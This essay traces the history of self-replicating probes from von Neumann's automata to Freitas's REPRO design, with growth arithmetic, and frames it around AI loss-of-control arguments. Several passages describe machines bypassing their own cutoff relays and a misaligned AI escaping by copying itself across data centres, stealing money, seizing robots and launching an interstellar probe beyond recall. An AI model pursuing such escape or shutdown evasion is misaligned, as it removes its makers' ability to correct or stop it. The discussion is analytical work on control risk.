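# The runaway self-replicating probe: a history from von Neumann's automata to arguments about AI escape

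## What a runaway probe is, and four ways of losing control of one

A runaway probe is a spacecraft that copies itself from star to star and that its makers can no longer stop, recall or correct. Nobody has built one, or even a machine that could copy itself from raw rock. The idea began with John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, and was later taken up by spacecraft engineers, novelists and astronomers who wondered about extraterrestrials. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now make the similar-sounding claim that nobody could ever recall an AI that had left Earth.

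Owners could lose control of a self-replicating probe without it ever leaving the solar system. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of NASA's 1980 summer study, describe a "Hive", an automated settlement in the asteroid belt. Its robots would mine asteroids, refine the ore with solar or fusion energy, and build solar power satellites, telescopes, spaceships or another Hive. Each Hive was expected to take five years to copy itself. Suppose a craft carrying such a factory lands on an asteroid and builds a second factory, and the two then build two more. The owners on Earth decide that four are enough and send a command that should cut the power, but the factories keep building a fifth after the command arrives.

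The case as described does not establish what went wrong. The engineers may never have fitted a cutoff that worked, or the machines may have found the cutoff and bypassed it. A standing production target may outrank the command, or the receiver in the third copy may have come out slightly faulty. These failures look the same from Earth but need different remedies, and an argument that establishes one can easily be mistaken for an argument about another.

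### The terms

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself from materials around it. A von Neumann probe is an interstellar spacecraft that copies itself at its destination and sends the copies on to further stars. It is named after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out the logic of machine reproduction. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) includes AI in the definition, since no human pilot could be aboard. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that such a probe needs a capable AI to function, and that its builders would have to constrain that AI to keep it from doing harm.

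A self-replicating probe does not have to be a runaway. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) distinguishes probes that replicate without a fixed limit from those that replicate within fixed bounds and those that do not replicate. A civilization could forbid the first kind and still allow the other two.

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the absence of any sign of them. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) gives the physicist Enrico Fermi's question as "Where is everyone?" Probes make the question harder to dismiss, because a single civilization that sent them could have reached every star by now. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes how the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened that reasoning with von Neumann's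 machines, because the makers of probes that copy themselves don't need to build the whole fleet.

Four more terms come from writing about AI. A superintelligence is an artificial mind far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. It is rogue when it acts outside their control, which it can do without being superintelligent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

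### Four failures under one word

The simplest failure is *uncontrolled growth*. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore imagined a barge that floats on the ocean and reproduces itself. As Freitas and Gilbreath retell it, one barge becomes millions within a few years, each returning to shore from time to time with salts, minerals and gold. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that the barges would crowd and collide, and that their wrecks would pile up on the seabed and along the coast. Each barge does what its designers wanted and needs hardly any intelligence, but there are too many of them.

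*Evasion of control* does require intelligence. The NASA team called the problem "unpluggability". A machine that builds things and repairs itself has to handle tools and examine its own components, so a sufficiently clever one could find a disabling device inside itself and wire around it. The factory on the asteroid, for example, might come across its own cutoff relay during a routine inspection. Freitas and Gilbreath report that the team tried to identify the least sophisticated machine that could do this, and that it listed the AI capabilities such a machine would need but reached no firm conclusion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on AI systems that seek power, because people would find it much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable.

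Control can also be lost when a machine correctly pursues *a purpose that is wrong or outdated*. In the NASA study's example, a literal-minded driver told to take a bulldozer into the parking lot will do so whether or not the lot is full of cars. On a long flight, an order that was sensible when given can become harmful. A probe instructed to break up icy moons for propellant might arrive after 5,000 years, when descendants of its makers are living on one of the moons. The probe would be working as designed, and even its cutoff might work, but no one left would know the code.

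The last way is *drift through copying errors*. In letters to *Physics Today* in March 1982, summarized in the scientific digest *Science Frontiers*, writers worried that radiation in space might alter a probe's programs and, with them, its objectives. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) describes how a mutated probe might stop exploring and prey on healthy probes, much like a cancer in a body.

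Copying errors can also arise in a probe's hardware. Cutting, weighing and welding are all slightly imprecise, and each generation's tools make the next generation's. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) explains that a line of probes could therefore deteriorate even if its software were copied perfectly. Such damage seems more likely to end an expansion than to turn it hostile, since a probe with bad enough parts cannot reproduce.

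Software errors are more worrying but also easier to catch. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) suggests that a simple checksum, a number computed from the program that comes out differently if the program has changed, might be enough to stop any mutated copy from starting up. A checksum on the program would not detect physical faults such as a worn lathe. Drift seems the least likely of the four routes to a dangerous machine, because an accidental change would have to break the makers' control while leaving the far more intricate process of reproduction intact. That could still happen somewhere among a very large number of copies.

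The failures can combine, and one can look like another. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) discusses a "kill" code that would disable any new probe whose design had strayed too far from the original. Mutation might also weaken that code. Observers on Earth would then see a probe that had escaped its off switch, although it had not tried to. With a misaligned AI, the wrong purpose comes first and gives the AI a reason to evade control, and growth follows once it has done so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes three ways of losing control of AI in general: the inability to set or reset goals, the failure of the control loop, and goal misalignment. The following sections use the four names given here.

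### How fast the numbers grow

The NASA study assumed a "seed" factory of 100 tons that could copy itself in one year. Call it 100 tonnes, or $10^5$ kg, and let the total double every year. After $n$ years the factories together weigh

$$M(n) = 10^5 \times 2^n \text{ kg}.$$

NASA gives the Moon's mass as about $7.3 \times 10^{22}$ kg, which is $7.3 \times 10^{17}$ times the mass of the seed. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 59.3, so the factories would outweigh the Moon in the sixtieth year. After fifty years they would amount to only about 0.15 percent of the Moon's mass. Nearly all the growth comes in the last decade, so people who waited until the factories became a nuisance would have little time to deal with them.

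Freitas and Gilbreath use a slightly different formula, $N(T) = e^{T/t}$, where $N$ is the number of machines after time $T$ and $t$ is the replication time. It multiplies the population by about 2.7 instead of 2 in each replication time, and would shorten the sixty years to 41. Both figures assume that every factory finds all the materials and energy it needs, so neither is a forecast. A shortage of one essential element would stop the growth long before the Moon was gone.

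Distance makes the doubling harder to stop. A radio command reaches the asteroid belt in under an hour. If the factory is orbiting a star ten light-years away, its report takes ten years to arrive and the order to stop takes another ten to go back. The population doubles twenty times in the meantime, so it is about a million times larger when the order arrives than when the report was sent.

Between the stars, however, doubling cannot last. Probes can settle only the places they have had time to reach, and those lie inside a sphere whose radius grows no faster than the probes travel. Freitas and Gilbreath write the limit as

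$$N(T) = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi d\,(VT)^3,$$

where $V$ is the speed at which the population spreads and $d$ is the number of useful sites per unit of volume. Twice the time gives eight times the volume. Put the other way round, the settled volume doubles whenever the elapsed time grows by about 26 percent. A thousand years into the expansion the next doubling takes another 260 years; a hundred thousand years in, it takes 26,000.

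This limit hardly matters inside a single solar system. The NASA study estimated that even a swarm large enough to enclose the Sun would never have to spread faster than about 100 metres per second. Between stars, the limit soon determines how fast the population can grow in most of the cases the study considered. Even so, the study estimated that the whole Milky Way could be surveyed in less than a million years, starting from one probe. That is slow compared with a population that doubles every year, but Tipler's argument has force because it is very quick compared with the age of the galaxy. The slower growth also doesn't make the outermost probes any easier to catch, because they keep moving at the same speed.

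### Hard to reverse and impossible to reverse

"It could never be recalled" may mean that recall would take enormous resources, or that no amount would be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers both in its definition of loss of control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases emergency planning on the difference between them. If control can still be regained, people need a plan for cutting the AI off from data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, and then for eliminating it before they switch those things back on. If it can't, no response plan will help, and all the useful work has to be done earlier. He argues that this earlier work can also make regaining control possible where it would otherwise be impossible,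 for instance by keeping the rapid shutdown of energy infrastructure under people's physical control.

Other definitions leave the line less clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to systems outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control", but a path may exist without being clear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, score a loss of control separately on severity and persistence. That separation is helpful, but their worst category, "strict" loss of control, requires both the greatest harm and permanence, so it excludes a dead probe coasting out of the solar system, which is beyond recall but harms nobody.

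For a runaway probe, "irreversible" is usefully defined by persistence alone. A loss of control is irreversible if nothing the makers could do, with the means they have or could build in time, would bring every copy back under control. Destroying most of the copies may not be enough. If the machines double yearly and a campaign destroys 999 out of every 1,000, the survivors make up the loss in about ten years. *Fermi and Lotka* argues that a single successful launch might be enough to fill the universe with probes, but also that probes may face much the same hazards as living things, so a line of them could die out. A missed copy therefore does not guarantee that the population returns, but it does mean the makers cannot be sure they have finished.

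The same reasoning appears in current writing about AI, with computers in place of asteroids. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), if one powerful AI system gets loose "there may be no wrestling back control". In that scenario, the AI spreads copies of itself across scattered data centres, steals money, takes over robots, and slowly rebuilds infrastructure that only it controls. This is digital escape, in which an AI copies itself to, or acts on, computers that its developers do not control. Everything in the scenario happens on Earth, where people could in principle reach and switch off each thing the AI depends on.

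In interstellar escape, the AI goes a step further and sends a probe to another star, carrying the AI itself and the means to rebuild its industry there. If the probe works, nobody can reach the new power stations and factories to shut them down, as Gruetzemacher would, and a loss of control that was extremely damaging to reverse may have become impossible to reverse. This step very closely resembles the old story of the runaway probe. The idea may come from that story, or two groups of people may have arrived at it separately, and in either case the argument could be sound or unsound. We therefore need to find out which parts of today's argument about AI escape came from this history, and whether those parts are sound.

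## The self-reproducing automaton: what von Neumann proved and what he did not propose

Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. Experience with factories suggests that it can't, since an assembly line makes cars but cars can't make an assembly line. A machine that makes another seems to need a complete plan of the product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan, so each generation ought to be simpler than the last. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann described this conflict and then showed on paper how a machine could reproduce without its offspring being simpler.

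He gave that paper as a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948 and published it in 1951. In December 1949 he gave five more lectures on the subject at the University of Illinois, and in 1952 and 1953 he worked on a long manuscript that he never finished. After his death in 1957, his colleague Arthur Burks edited the lectures and the manuscript, completed the design, and published the result as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The recording of the Illinois lectures is lost and the typescript had many gaps, so some of the wording is Burks's reconstruction.

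According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, von Neumann studied self-reproduction because he wanted principles for designing immensely complicated machines that could tackle scientific and engineering problems, not because he had space travel in mind. He thought reproduction and evolution might be a way to get such machines.

### How a machine can carry its own plan

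Freitas and Gilbreath list several arguments that machine reproduction is impossible. One is an infinite regress. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it has to include a description of the description, and so on. If the machine has no stored description and inspects itself instead, the inspecting part can't inspect itself, although two such parts could inspect each other.

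Von Neumann also faced this difficulty as a problem of size. On the grid he used in his later work, a machine that fills a rectangle of $n$ cells can't contain its own description, which needs at least $2n + 12$ cells. The state of each cell takes at least one cell to write down, and the comma after it takes another. A machine of 100 cells would need a description at least 212 cells long.

Von Neumann's solution uses three machines and a tape. Let $\varphi(X)$ be a description of a machine $X$, written on the tape in a simple code.

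- $A$ is the *universal constructor*. Given $\varphi(X)$, it builds $X$, for any $X$ that the available kinds of parts allow.
- $B$ is a copier. Given any description, it makes another one like it, without interpreting it.
- $C$ is a controller. It sets $A$ to build $X$, sets $B$ to copy $\varphi(X)$, puts the copy into the new machine, and lets the result go.

None of the three machines can reproduce alone. But $X$ can be any machine, including $A+B+C$. Given $\varphi(A+B+C)$, the three together produce another $A+B+C$ with its own copy of $\varphi(A+B+C)$, so the new machine can reproduce too.

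The regress disappears because the description covers only $A$, $B$ and $C$, not itself. The new machine gets its description from the copier, which can copy a tape without a description of what is on it. A photocopier can likewise copy its own manual even though the manual doesn't describe itself. So the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. Von Neumann pointed out that the definition isn't circular either, because he had specified $A$, $B$ and $C$ for any $X$ before he chose a particular $X$.

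Von Neumann gave two reasons for having $B$ copy a description rather than the machine itself. The parts of a machine connect in every direction, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already copied. More seriously, probing a working machine may set parts of it in motion, changing the original before $B$ has finished copying it. A tape avoids both problems because it is linear and reading it does not activate it.

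In the 1949 version, $A$ uses up the description it builds from. If $B$ turns one description into two, $A$ consumes one and the other goes to the child, so the parent can't reproduce again. After twenty rounds there are 21 machines, and only the youngest can reproduce. Burks adds in a note that if $B$ turns one description into three, parent and child each end up with one. The population then doubles every round and exceeds a million after twenty rounds. Whether self-reproduction leads to exponential growth in this scheme therefore depends on whether the designer sets $B$ to produce two descriptions or three.

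Living cells also use their genetic material twice, reading DNA to make proteins and separately copying it for the daughter cell. Von Neumann made the comparison with genes himself, but warned that a real gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete description. He needed only one working method to answer the claim that machines could not reproduce themselves, and there are others. Freitas and Gilbreath describe designs from the 1970s by Richard Laing in which one machine inspects another and builds a duplicate from what it finds. They also describe a design in which a machine stores part of its description and infers the rest.

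### Inheritance and the complexity threshold

Suppose the description includes a further machine, $F$, that has nothing to do with reproduction. Then

$$(A+B+C) + \varphi(A+B+C+F) \;\longrightarrow\; (A+B+C+F) + \varphi(A+B+C+F).$$

The child has $F$, which its parent lacked, and passes both $F$ and the description of $F$ to its own offspring. The scheme would work equally well whether $F$ were a telescope or a bomb.

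The effect of a random change to the tape depends on where it falls. A change in the passage that describes $A$, $B$ or $C$ will usually leave the next generation sterile. A change in the passage that describes $F$ produces offspring with an altered $F'$, which they pass on when they reproduce. If $F$ itself is damaged but the tape is intact, the offspring are unaffected, because they are built from the tape. Von Neumann suggested including the capacity for inheritable change in the definition of self-reproduction, because otherwise a growing crystal would qualify.

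Von Neumann concluded that a machine with too few parts can only make machines simpler than itself, but that above some threshold of complication it can make its equal or something more complicated. By "complication" he meant roughly how difficult and involved a machine's operations can be, and he admitted he couldn't measure it. If the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds, he guessed that the minimum would run into millions of parts, though he said he had no good estimate. The universal constructor supports the claim that some machines lie above the threshold, but it doesn't show where the threshold is.

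Von Neumann said that above the minimum, the making of machines can become "explosive". He meant growth in ability rather than in numbers, since each machine might make others more capable than itself. Whether a line of machines would improve is much less certain. $A$ can build something larger than itself only if it receives a larger description, which has to come from a designer or from lucky mutations. Von Neumann listed evolution among his questions but did not claim a full answer, partly because he would first have had to say what made one machine more "efficient" than another.

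### A lake of parts and a grid of cells

The scheme so far could apply to almost any kind of machine. To show that it would work, von Neumann needed to specify a definite set of parts and rules. His first attempt was what Burks named the *kinematic model*. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes it as an endless lake with loose parts drifting on the surface. The machine floats among them, catches one, identifies it, and joins it to the growing offspring if the tape calls for it.

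In June 1948, von Neumann described to a small group of friends eight kinds of parts for a self-reproducing automaton. Four of them process signals. The others are a rigid girder, a welder, a cutter, and a muscle that shrinks to nothing when stimulated. The automaton can tell some parts apart by sending a signal into them, since a muscle contracts and a girder does nothing. Its tape is a zigzag of girders, in which an extra girder sticking out stands for 1 and a bare corner for 0.

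This is easy to picture but hard to make rigorous, because it requires exact rules for how every part drifts, collides and joins. Burks doubted that this was worth the effort, because the motion in the model is too unlike real physics to teach anyone about physics and only makes the questions about logic and organization harder to study. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid instead, and von Neumann took up the idea in his manuscript of 1952 and 1953.

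In this *cellular model* the world is an endless sheet of squares, or cells, each in one of 29 states. At each tick of a clock, a cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Sixteen carry signals in one of the four directions, and four more join and branch those signals. The remaining eight occur only briefly, while a blank cell is turning into a working one. A machine is a pattern of working cells. To reproduce, it grows an arm into blank territory and sends pulses along it that change the cells at the tip one at a time. The offspring stays inert while it is being built. When the parent has finished, it starts the offspring with a pulse and draws back the arm.

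Freitas and Gilbreath observe that a machine on the grid can't simply move; its pattern has to disappear in one place and reappear in another. The machine also can't check the state of an arbitrary cell, so it has little ability to repair itself or other machines, and a stray signal can easily disrupt it. A 1955 estimate cited in *From Idea to Reality* puts the size of a machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

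From this work Freitas and Gilbreath extract four properties that von Neumann thought a self-reproducing machine should have:

1. *Logical universality*: it can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can.
2. *Construction capability*: it can handle information, energy and materials of the kind it consists of.
3. *Constructional universality*: it can build any finite machine that a given set of part types allows, as long as the supply of parts lasts.
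4. *Self-reproduction*: it can build itself. This follows from the other three if the machine consists of those parts and has its own description.

They credit von Neumann with a formal demonstration that the cellular model has all four. That is a little generous, because his manuscript ended before the tape unit was finished and some of its errors required considerable redesign. Burks worked out the corrections and wrote the final chapter, which completes the machine, so both men deserve credit for the result.

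### What the proof takes for granted

Both models supply the machine with everything it needs. The lake never runs out of girders and muscles, and the grid has blank cells in every direction. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that by taking the parts as given, he had thrown half the problem "out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He also set aside fuel and energy, though he thought he might later add a battery to the list of parts.

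A proof of this kind establishes less when the parts can already do more. The NASA team imagined a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. It does make a working copy of itself, but only because someone else has already built nearly all of the copy. Von Neumann's parts are much simpler, but a factory on an asteroid would have to start with something simpler still, rock. *More Recent Developments* recounts that the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen* (frame) for everything a replicator needs from outside: raw materials, energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. A replicator that needs a more elaborate frame is less independent.

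Closure is the degree to which a replicating system can make the parts, materials and energy its copies need. It is hard to achieve because each solution creates new requirements. If a factory lacks drill bits, it needs a machine to make them. That machine needs hardened steel, the steel needs a furnace, and the furnace needs a heat-resistant lining. The designer has to keep adding equipment until the list of things to make stops growing. The computer scientist Michael Arbib called this the "fixed point problem of components".

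Almost complete closure may be enough near Earth. A 100-tonne factory that can make 99 percent of its own mass would need one tonne of imported parts for each copy, probably parts such as computer chips. Ten doublings would produce 1,023 new factories and use 1,023 tonnes of imports, which a lunar industry might be able to supply. At another star, no imports would arrive. If a probe brought ten tonnes of chips, it and its descendants could add a total of ten factories to the first before expansion stopped. An interstellar replicator therefore needs complete closure, and von Neumann's proof doesn't show that any real machine could achieve it.

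The proof also doesn't cover goals or whether the makers could stop the machine. $C$ is a controller only in the sense that it switches $A$ and $B$ on in the right order. The constructor builds whatever the tape describes. Freitas and Gilbreath compare this to a cell infected by a virus, which follows the virus's instructions and makes more viruses until it bursts. So the theory supports neither the idea that replicators tend to escape their makers nor the idea that they would stay obedient.

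Von Neumann's proof gives only limited support to predictions that someone will build a self-replicating machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who expected self-replicating automata to appear eventually because they are possible in principle. Von Neumann proved that they are possible in principle in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. But a logical proof can't remove the remaining obstacles, which are mining, energy, repair and closure.

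### The spacecraft he did not propose

Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that von Neumann ever described a self-replicating machine in connection with interstellar exploration or communication, though people often credit him with the idea. They object to the name "von Neumann probe" because it suggests that he proposed such probes. They add that "von Neumann machine" already means the ordinary computer that keeps its program in memory, which he did describe and help to build. They prefer the term "self-replicating probes".

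In his 1948 and 1949 accounts of self-reproduction, von Neumann put the machine in a reservoir of parts, and in the plan for his later manuscript he put it on a grid. None of these passages mentions a spacecraft. The nearest thing in the Illinois lectures is a remark that computers would become important when they could control complicated machinery, such as a missile or a plane in flight, but these vehicles don't copy themselves. A letter or a remembered conversation might still turn up, but for now there is no evidence that he proposed a self-reproducing probe. According to *More Recent Developments*, the physicist J. D. Bernal proposed a self-reproducing spacecraft 45 years before Arbib did so in 1974, and therefore well before von Neumann's lectures. Tipler was using the name "von Neumann probe" by 1980.

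Crediting von Neumann with the probe can also mislead readers about what he proved. If he had designed it, his proof might seem to cover its ability to survive on the resources of an unfamiliar solar system, and perhaps its tendency to spread. His contribution was to answer people who said that no machine could copy itself. Others supplied everything that would make such a machine a spacecraft or cause it to spread out of control.

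## From messenger probe to self-reproducing probe: Bernal, Bracewell and Freitas

Several people could be credited with first proposing a self-reproducing interstellar probe, depending on how much of the idea a proposal has to contain. In 1929 Bernal described vessels that would reproduce and eventually leave the solar system, but they would house thousands of people. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed an automatic messenger to other stars that did not reproduce. In 1974 Michael Arbib combined the two ideas in a short passage of a paper about communication. Robert Freitas published a design in 1980 and remarked that nobody had yet seriously considered whether such a probe was feasible.

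### Bernal's globes

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal expected people to move from Earth into hollow globes about ten miles across, each home to twenty or thirty thousand. The builders would hollow out an asteroid and make the first shell from the material they removed. A transparent skin would let in sunlight, which would power the whole globe much as it does a plant, in this case an enormous single-celled one.

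Bernal introduced reproduction to solve a practical problem. The shell has to hold the air in, so the inhabitants couldn't keep rebuilding it to suit themselves. Borrowing from animals, he suggested that the colonists might assemble a better globe inside the old one and break the old one open, as a crustacean sheds its shell, or add new sections in a spiral, like a mollusc. He thought it more likely that they would build a new globe against the outside of the old one and leave it attached until it could support itself, which is roughly how single-celled animals multiply.

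Bernal also expected the globes to compete for sunlight and asteroids as they multiplied. Sooner or later this competition, or the approaching failure of the Sun, would drive a colony out of the solar system. The voyage would take hundreds or thousands of years, so only the colonists' remote descendants would arrive. He thought that people used to living in space would probably not stop until they had settled most of the stars.

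Bernal's globe was the first design for a self-reproducing spacecraft, if the crew counts as part of the craft. But people would run the workshops where the globe's growth was planned, and nothing in Bernal's account suggests that an empty globe would go on reproducing. If there were too many globes, someone would have to persuade the inhabitants to stop building them. They might refuse, but that would be a political problem, whereas a runaway probe has no crew to persuade.

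### Bracewell's messenger

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, credits Bracewell's two-page *Nature* paper, "Communications from Superior Galactic Communities", as the first serious proposal to explore other stars with probes. He summarizes Bracewell's argument that civilizations about 10 light-years apart on average should use radio. At about 1,000 light-years, communication is practically impossible because messages take too long and the two sides can hardly find each other. At about 100 light-years, the best way to make contact is to send an automatic messenger.

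Distance matters so much partly because the number of stars to search grows rapidly with it. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) assume about 4.3 habitable star systems in every 10,000 cubic light-years of the galaxy's disc. That gives about two within 10 light-years of home, 1,800 within 100 light-years, and 1.8 million within 1,000. A civilization can easily keep a radio telescope pointed at two stars. With 1,800 it has to choose, and it may pick the wrong one or listen a thousand years before anyone there has built a transmitter. A probe that has already reached the right system can wait until the inhabitants start to broadcast, pick up their signals from close by, and answer within seconds.

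In Bracewell's scenario, the probe enters the solar system, detects radio emissions from Earth that don't look natural, and settles into an orbit near the planet. When it receives a transmission, it sends an exact copy back to the source. People on Earth would hear their own broadcast return with a delay and, Bracewell hoped, realize that something was out there. Language lessons and then conversation would follow.

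The probe must recognize a signal, choose an orbit, learn a language from strangers and decide what to tell them, all without advice. If it asked its makers, 100 light-years away, whether a signal was artificial, their answer would arrive 200 years later. So the makers had already given up detailed control of the probe before anyone suggested that it should copy itself. But they still controlled how many probes there were. If they regretted the project, they could stop launching probes, and those already launched would wear out.

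### Putting the two ideas together

Konrad Zuse may have taken the first step after Bracewell. According to *More Recent Developments*, he mentioned space travel and exploration among the distant-future uses of self-reproducing machines in a 1967 article on the subject. Mentioning these uses is not the same as describing a spacecraft that copies itself.

Freeman Dyson came close to the idea of a self-reproducing probe in 1972, but he kept self-reproducing machines separate from interstellar expansion. In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, a London lecture in Bernal's honour later reprinted on the web (Dyson, 2002), he imagined a single "egg" machine that, with the right program, could grow into an industrial complex of any size. It could build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He thought people might prefer to limit such machines on Earth, but on the Moon, on Mars and among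 the asteroids they could multiply using sunlight and rock. The machines were not spacecraft themselves, and Dyson kept them in the inner solar system.

Dyson thought plants would carry out the wider expansion. He thought biologists could design trees to grow on comets, with seeds that would drift through space to other comets, spreading a "wave of life" across the galaxy without end. He welcomed this prospect, even though nobody could call back such a self-reproducing system.

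In the full text of the lecture, which McNeil later posted to an internet discussion group, Dyson also proposes a safeguard for artificial microbes. He wants those used in sewage works and factories to eat one another when their food runs out, so that none remain. He proposes no such safeguard for the self-reproducing machines. He says only that their programs will remain "always under human control", and gives no reason for thinking so.

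In a 1974 paper on the likelihood of communicating intelligences on other planets, Arbib proposed a true self-reproducing interstellar probe, a machine that would reproduce each time it had travelled a certain distance. Most people who had written about contact with other civilizations had assumed it would be by radio. A radio signal weakens as it spreads out, but Arbib's machines would form a sphere expanding from the home planet without growing farther apart, so their message would be as strong at the edge of the sphere as near the centre.

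In his scheme, each machine needs to reproduce less as the machines move outward. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so keeping the density of machines constant takes four times as many when the radius doubles. Between the first stop and the second, each machine has to become four, but between the tenth and the eleventh, ten machines need only become about twelve. If every machine doubled at every stop, there would be about 520,000 at the twentieth stop for each one at the first, when 400 would be enough. Most of the machines would therefore have to not reproduce at most of the later stops, and they would need a rule for deciding which ones do. They would also have to adjust their stops to the positions of the stars, since there is very little building material between them.

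In the next few years the idea reached general readers. Freitas mentions that Nigel Calder's *Spaceships of the Mind* (1978) and Chris Boyce's *Extraterrestrial Encounter* (1979) briefly discussed replicating machines in space. Dyson returned to the subject in *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), with thought experiments in which self-reproducing machines transform deserts on Earth and make other planets habitable. *More Recent Developments* recounts that he was struck by how the work grows exponentially without further human effort once the first machine is running, so people seem to get "something for nothing". He wondered whether economics would have to change.

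The name "von Neumann probe" appears on page 276 of Tipler's 1980 paper on extraterrestrials, the earliest use that *More Recent Developments* cites. Freitas published his design the same year and discussed von Neumann's theory, but he called the probe a "self-reproducing starprobe", and he and Francisco Valdes used similar wording in their comparison. So Tipler probably coined the name, though an earlier printed use could turn up.

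Tipler chose von Neumann's design because a probe that was a universal constructor could use the resources of a whole solar system to make anything its owners had plans for. They could radio it plans for new inventions after it arrived, so it would never become obsolete. This argument assumes that the probe goes on accepting instructions from home. If it does, its makers could presumably also order it to stop.

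### Freitas's REPRO

Freitas began with Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an unmanned ship that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light-years away. His own probe, REPRO, would have to stop in order to reproduce, which makes it extremely heavy. Daedalus needed about 100 tonnes at launch for each tonne of payload. At that ratio, bringing a payload of 1,000 tonnes to rest takes a ship of about 100,000 tonnes. A still larger stage has to accelerate that ship, so the ratio applies a second time, and the total comes to 10.7 million tonnes, about 200 times the mass of Daedalus. About 94 percent of this is fuel. REPRO would accelerate for four years to reach 12 percent of the speed of light, coast for 43 years, and slow down for about four more.

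On arrival, REPRO goes into orbit around a small moon of a gas giant like Jupiter. It lands a package of robots and computers, SEED, which spends 500 years building an industrial complex, FACTORY. FACTORY builds a new REPRO in another 500 years, and might keep building one every 500 years until it wears out. The moon supplies the metals. Refineries hanging from balloons in the planet's atmosphere collect helium-3 and deuterium for the fusion engines.

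| Part of the system | Mass in kg | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | $4.43 \times 10^5$ | 443 |
| FACTORY when complete | $3.46 \times 10^8$ | 346,000 |
| REPRO without fuel | $5.60 \times 10^8$ | 560,000 |
| REPRO with fuel | $1.07 \times 10^{10}$ | 10.7 million |

SEED carries six copies of the plans in stores that Freitas calls Caches. Each holds about $9 \times 10^{12}$ bits (a terabyte) and describes the starship, SEED and FACTORY. Three Caches stay near the works. Robots bury the other three in rock on the far side of the moon, so that a disaster at the works can't destroy them all. The computers read two Caches at a time and consult a third if they disagree. As in von Neumann's scheme, no Cache fully describes itself, but each has instructions for copying its contents onto a blank one.

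The difficult part is closure, the requirement that the factory supply all its own materials. FACTORY has to process 3,860 kg of rock every second for 500 years, which is more than 100,000 kg of rock for each kilogram of finished probe, excluding fuel. About two-thirds of that rock is needed for molybdenum alone, because the probe requires some 64,000 tonnes of it and the rock contains less than two parts per million. Freitas suggests redesigning the probe around more common elements, which he thinks could reduce its mass or its replication time by a factor of ten or more.

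Microchips are nearly as big a problem. At the productivity of 1970s chip factories, SEED would need 709 tonnes of robots to make the chips for FACTORY's computers in time, and a similar mass of robots to assemble them, but SEED itself weighs only 443 tonnes. To solve this, Freitas has some of the robots make only more robots for the first 267 years. The enlarged workforce then rebuilds itself as chip-makers. This relies on the demanding assumption that robots for heavy industry and robots for microelectronics can share most of their modules.

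### Why build a factory first?

SEED grows exponentially because it makes the same kinds of modules that it consists of. If $M_S$ is its mass on landing and $X$ its growth rate, then after $t$ years the mass is

$$M(t) = M_S\, e^{Xt}.$$

To grow from 443 tonnes to 346,000 is to grow 781-fold. The natural logarithm of 781 is 6.66, so over 500 years $X = 6.66/500$, or about 1.3 percent a year. The doubling time follows:

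$$\frac{\ln 2}{X} = \frac{500 \times 0.693}{6.66} \approx 52 \text{ years}.$$

If SEED skipped building FACTORY and started on a new REPRO as soon as it landed, the job would take about 390,000 years. SEED can make 1.3 percent of its own mass per year, or about 5.9 tonnes of its own kind of hardware. Starship materials are about four times harder to extract from the rock, so it could make only about 1.44 tonnes of starship per year, and an unfuelled REPRO weighs 560,000 tonnes. FACTORY is 781 times larger than SEED and can build a REPRO in 500 years. SEED needs 500 years to build FACTORY first, so the total is 1,000 years.

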